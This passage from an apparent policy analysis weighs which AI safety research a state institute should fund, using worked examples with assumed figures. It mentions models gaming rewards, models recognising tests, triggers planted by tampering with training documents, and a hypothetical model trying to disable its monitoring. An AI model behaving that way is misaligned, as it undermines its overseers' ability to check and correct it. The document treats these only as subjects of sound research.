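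Foundations also look for neglected work. Schmidt Sciences, for example, invited proposals on the risks from large groups of interacting AI agents because it expected market forces to leave some of those risks unaddressed. It named the Scaling Trust programme at ARIA, a government agency, as one of its inspirations, so both organisations have chosen to fund work on much the same problem. Their projects may complement each other, but another funder that checked only the labs' plans would think nobody was funding this work. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) has proposed an effort to clarify where money for AI safety research goes, which would help institutes work out who else might act.

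### The answers

The answers in the table are judgements about how things stood in December 2026.

| | Debate theory | Tampering | Training records | Deference study | Repeat of a lab's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is missing elsewhere? | Very little | Intelligence about the hostile service | Saved copies and reward records from all four labs | Five years of steady funding | The lab's model, and testers with nothing to sell |
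| Who else could get it? | Labs, universities and non-profits | Only people with clearance | Anyone whom all four labs agree to admit | A university with a long grant | METR and similar groups, if the lab agrees |
| Delay if the state stays out | Perhaps a year | Until someone finds the triggers by chance | Many years, perhaps for ever | Two or three years, with the early data lost | Months, by which time the lab may have replaced the model |
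| What would it displace? | Other work on debate, unless newcomers do it | Other security testing | Some research on how training shapes models | Very little alignment research | Tests of other new models |
| Can people use and check the result? | Anyone can check the proofs, but applying them is harder | The agency can check it, the public can't | Yes, if the labs allow enough detail | Yes, but assistants will have changed | A failure is convincing, a pass less so |
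| Verdict | Pay newcomers to do it | Give outsiders an imitation and do the last check inside | No, unless a law provides access; then let others do the research | Pay a university | Yes, if no independent group has done it |

### Debate theory and a lab's announcement

The debate project is a close call, and an example with assumed figures shows what the verdict depends on. The project costs £1 million, and its result is useful only if it arrives by the end of 2028. Other groups have a 50% chance of producing that result by then. The institute has other good uses for its money, so it wants each £1 million to raise the chance of success by at least 3 percentage points.

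Suppose the institute hires three theorists, two of them from groups that already work on debate. The other groups' chance of success falls from 0.50 to 0.47, and the new team's own chance is 0.20. If the two efforts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.80 × 0.53), or 0.576, a gain of 7.6 points. If the new team succeeds only when the others do, the chance is 0.47, so the institute has spent £1 million and made success 3 points less likely. Halfway between these cases, the gain is 2.3 points, which is slightly too low.

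The institute could instead give the money to psychologists and economists who study errors of judgement and would otherwise work on something unrelated. The existing groups then lose nobody, so their chance of success stays at 0.50. The newcomers' chance is only 0.15, because they have to learn the field, but they are more likely to try something different. If their chance of success were completely independent of the existing groups', funding them would raise the overall chance by 7.5 percentage points. Even three-quarters of that gain, 5.6 points, would make the project worth funding.

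Now suppose a lab announces the same project, and the others' chance rises to 80%. (It doesn't rise to 100%, because labs drop projects and don't publish everything.) The newcomers would add only about 2 points, so the institute should turn them down. It should do the same whenever the others' chance is above about 73%.

Someone who expects AI to speed up theoretical work might already put the chance above that. But this project needs experiments with people as well as proofs, because it depends on an accurate description of how people misjudge arguments. A lab's announcement would matter less if the lab planned to study only the mathematics.

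### Training records and a new law

For the training-records project, the institute can only ask for access, as anyone else can. The study needs all four labs, because the lab whose models game their rewards most is also the most likely to refuse.

Again, the figures are assumptions. A non-profit asks the four labs for their records, and each has a 60% chance of agreeing. If the labs decide independently, the chance that all four agree is 0.60⁴, or 13%. With complete records, the researchers have a 70% chance of finding out when the gaming starts, so the overall chance of an answer is 9%.

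The institute may be slightly more persuasive because it can keep the records more secure. If that raises each lab's chance of agreeing to 65%, the overall chance rises to about 12%. The project costs £2 million, so it would need to add 6 percentage points to meet the same standard as the debate project, but it adds only about 3.

A new law requiring labs to keep these records and share them for research would reverse the verdict. Some records would still be missing or unreadable. If the chance of a complete set were 0.85, the non-profit's chance of an answer would be 0.85 × 0.70, or about 60%, which is 50 points higher than without the law.

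The institute's own researchers might do a little better than the non-profit, because they would work closely with the officials who request the records. If their chance of success with complete records is 75%, their overall chance is 64%. That is only 4 percentage points more, which is too small a gain to justify spending £2 million on research staff. The institute should use the law to get the records, pay a few engineers to check that they are complete, and let the non-profit do the research.

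A voluntary agreement could reverse the verdict again. If all four labs promised to share their records with vetted researchers, and there was an 80% chance that the researchers received the complete set, the non-profit would have a 56% chance of getting an answer without any law. The law would raise that chance by less than 4 percentage points.

An agreement with one lab would help much less. AISI has a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Even if a memorandum like that guaranteed access to one lab's training records, the other three would still have to agree, and the chance of an answer would rise only from 9% to 15%.

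The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labs decide independently. They may not, because once two labs have joined a study, the others may worry about how a refusal would look. If all four labs always made the same choice, there would be a 60% chance that they all joined, and the non-profit's chance of getting an answer without a law would be 42%. The law would then add about 18 percentage points instead of 50. That is still a large gain for one study, but one study wouldn't justify passing a law, and the law's full value would depend on what else researchers did with the access.

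### When only the state can act but the result matters little

The tampering project has the strongest claim to be additional, because nobody outside government knows what the hostile service has done. Outside teams could still do most of the research on an invented attack of the same kind, leaving only the final check to cleared staff. If the hostile service's method became public, labs could search for the triggers themselves, and the institute would have little left to contribute.

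But suppose the only model at risk sorts letters in one department, which could replace it with a safe one for £200,000. Finding the triggers is then worth at most about £200,000. If the project raises the chance of finding them from 5% to 75%, its expected value is at most about £140,000. At a cost of £1 million, it would be a poor use of money, even though almost all of the benefit is additional.

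The result would be worth far more if the doctored documents had also reached models that write software for power stations, or if the department had no safe replacement. The institute therefore has to ask where the affected models are used before it asks who else could find the triggers. The Alignment Project's questions about relevance and practical use help with the first question, but they don't measure additionality.

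The £1 million standard in the debate example also hides differences in value, because it treats a percentage point as equally valuable whatever the research is about. An institute that used it to compare the debate and tampering projects would fund the letter-sorting model, because 70 points for £1 million would seem good value.

### A study that can't start late

The deference study needs neither secrets nor legal powers. The AI Security Institute already has related plans to track overreliance on AI and to test whether people who ask AI about their health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off.

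A university could run the study if someone promised the money. Paying each participant £30 a year would cost up to £600,000 over five years, not counting staff and software. If 15% of participants dropped out after each yearly round, about 2,100 of the original 4,000 would remain for the fifth, so a much smaller study could end with too few people to detect a modest change.

The best argument for state funding is that postponing the first round would lose data. If a university found the money in 2029 instead of 2027, its results would arrive two years late, and it could only ask participants to remember how they had treated AI advice in 2027, which would be a poor substitute for a record made at the time.

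Instead of doing the research itself, the institute could pay a university to begin at once, then look for another funder to share the later costs. An existing survey might reduce or remove the need for the institute's money. Understanding Society, for example, has followed British households since 2009, and its funders could agree to give some of its participants the advice tasks every year.

The results could still be hard to interpret, because the assistants of 2031 will be very different from those of 2027. People may follow AI advice more often simply because it has improved, which would be reasonable. Researchers could partly solve this by keeping the share of wrong advice the same in every round and telling participants what it is. If participants still followed more of the bad advice each year, better advice in the tasks could not be the reason. They might, however, have carried over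 a habit from using better assistants at home, which would also be useful to know.

### Repeating a lab's tests

The repeat is valuable mainly if the institute is the first independent group to do it. With the figures used earlier for a lab's training method, a first successful repeat raises the chance that the claim is true by about 25 percentage points, and a second, equally reliable one raises it by only about 4 more. If METR had already done the work with good access to the model, the institute would probably do better to test something else.

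Since models can recognise tests, a failure is more informative than a pass. If the model tries to disable its monitoring in one of the institute's new tests, the lab has to explain that behaviour, whatever its own tests found. The institute should therefore prioritise testing situations that the lab left out over reproducing the lab's scores.

This would go slightly beyond the present plans of the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has a team that examines how it and other organisations measure what AI models can do, and that aims to be an independent voice on the quality of those measurements. Checking a claim that a model is aligned also involves measuring what the model tends to do, which is harder.

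Private companies could take on some of the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British companies that test AI become trusted providers. The UK Accreditation Service would certify those that meet AISI's requirements. A certified company could rerun a lab's tests and report whether it got the same results. But if the lab chose and paid the company, the repeat tests would be much less independent. A government could avoid this by choosing the company itself and charging the lab.

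The institute's own staff would have an advantage when a claim was politically sensitive. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, AISI belongs to neither of the AI superpowers, so it is well suited to act as an honest broker. An American company might trust a British finding about a Chinese model more than a Chinese one, and Beijing might trust a British finding about an American model more than an American one.

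The main drawback is time, because the staff who would repeat the lab's tests also test other models before release. A month spent on one lab's claim might leave another lab's new model unexamined. The institute could reduce this risk by rerunning a small random sample of the lab's tests. If the scores matched, it could spend the rest of the month on its own tests, and if they didn't, it would already have a result worth publishing.
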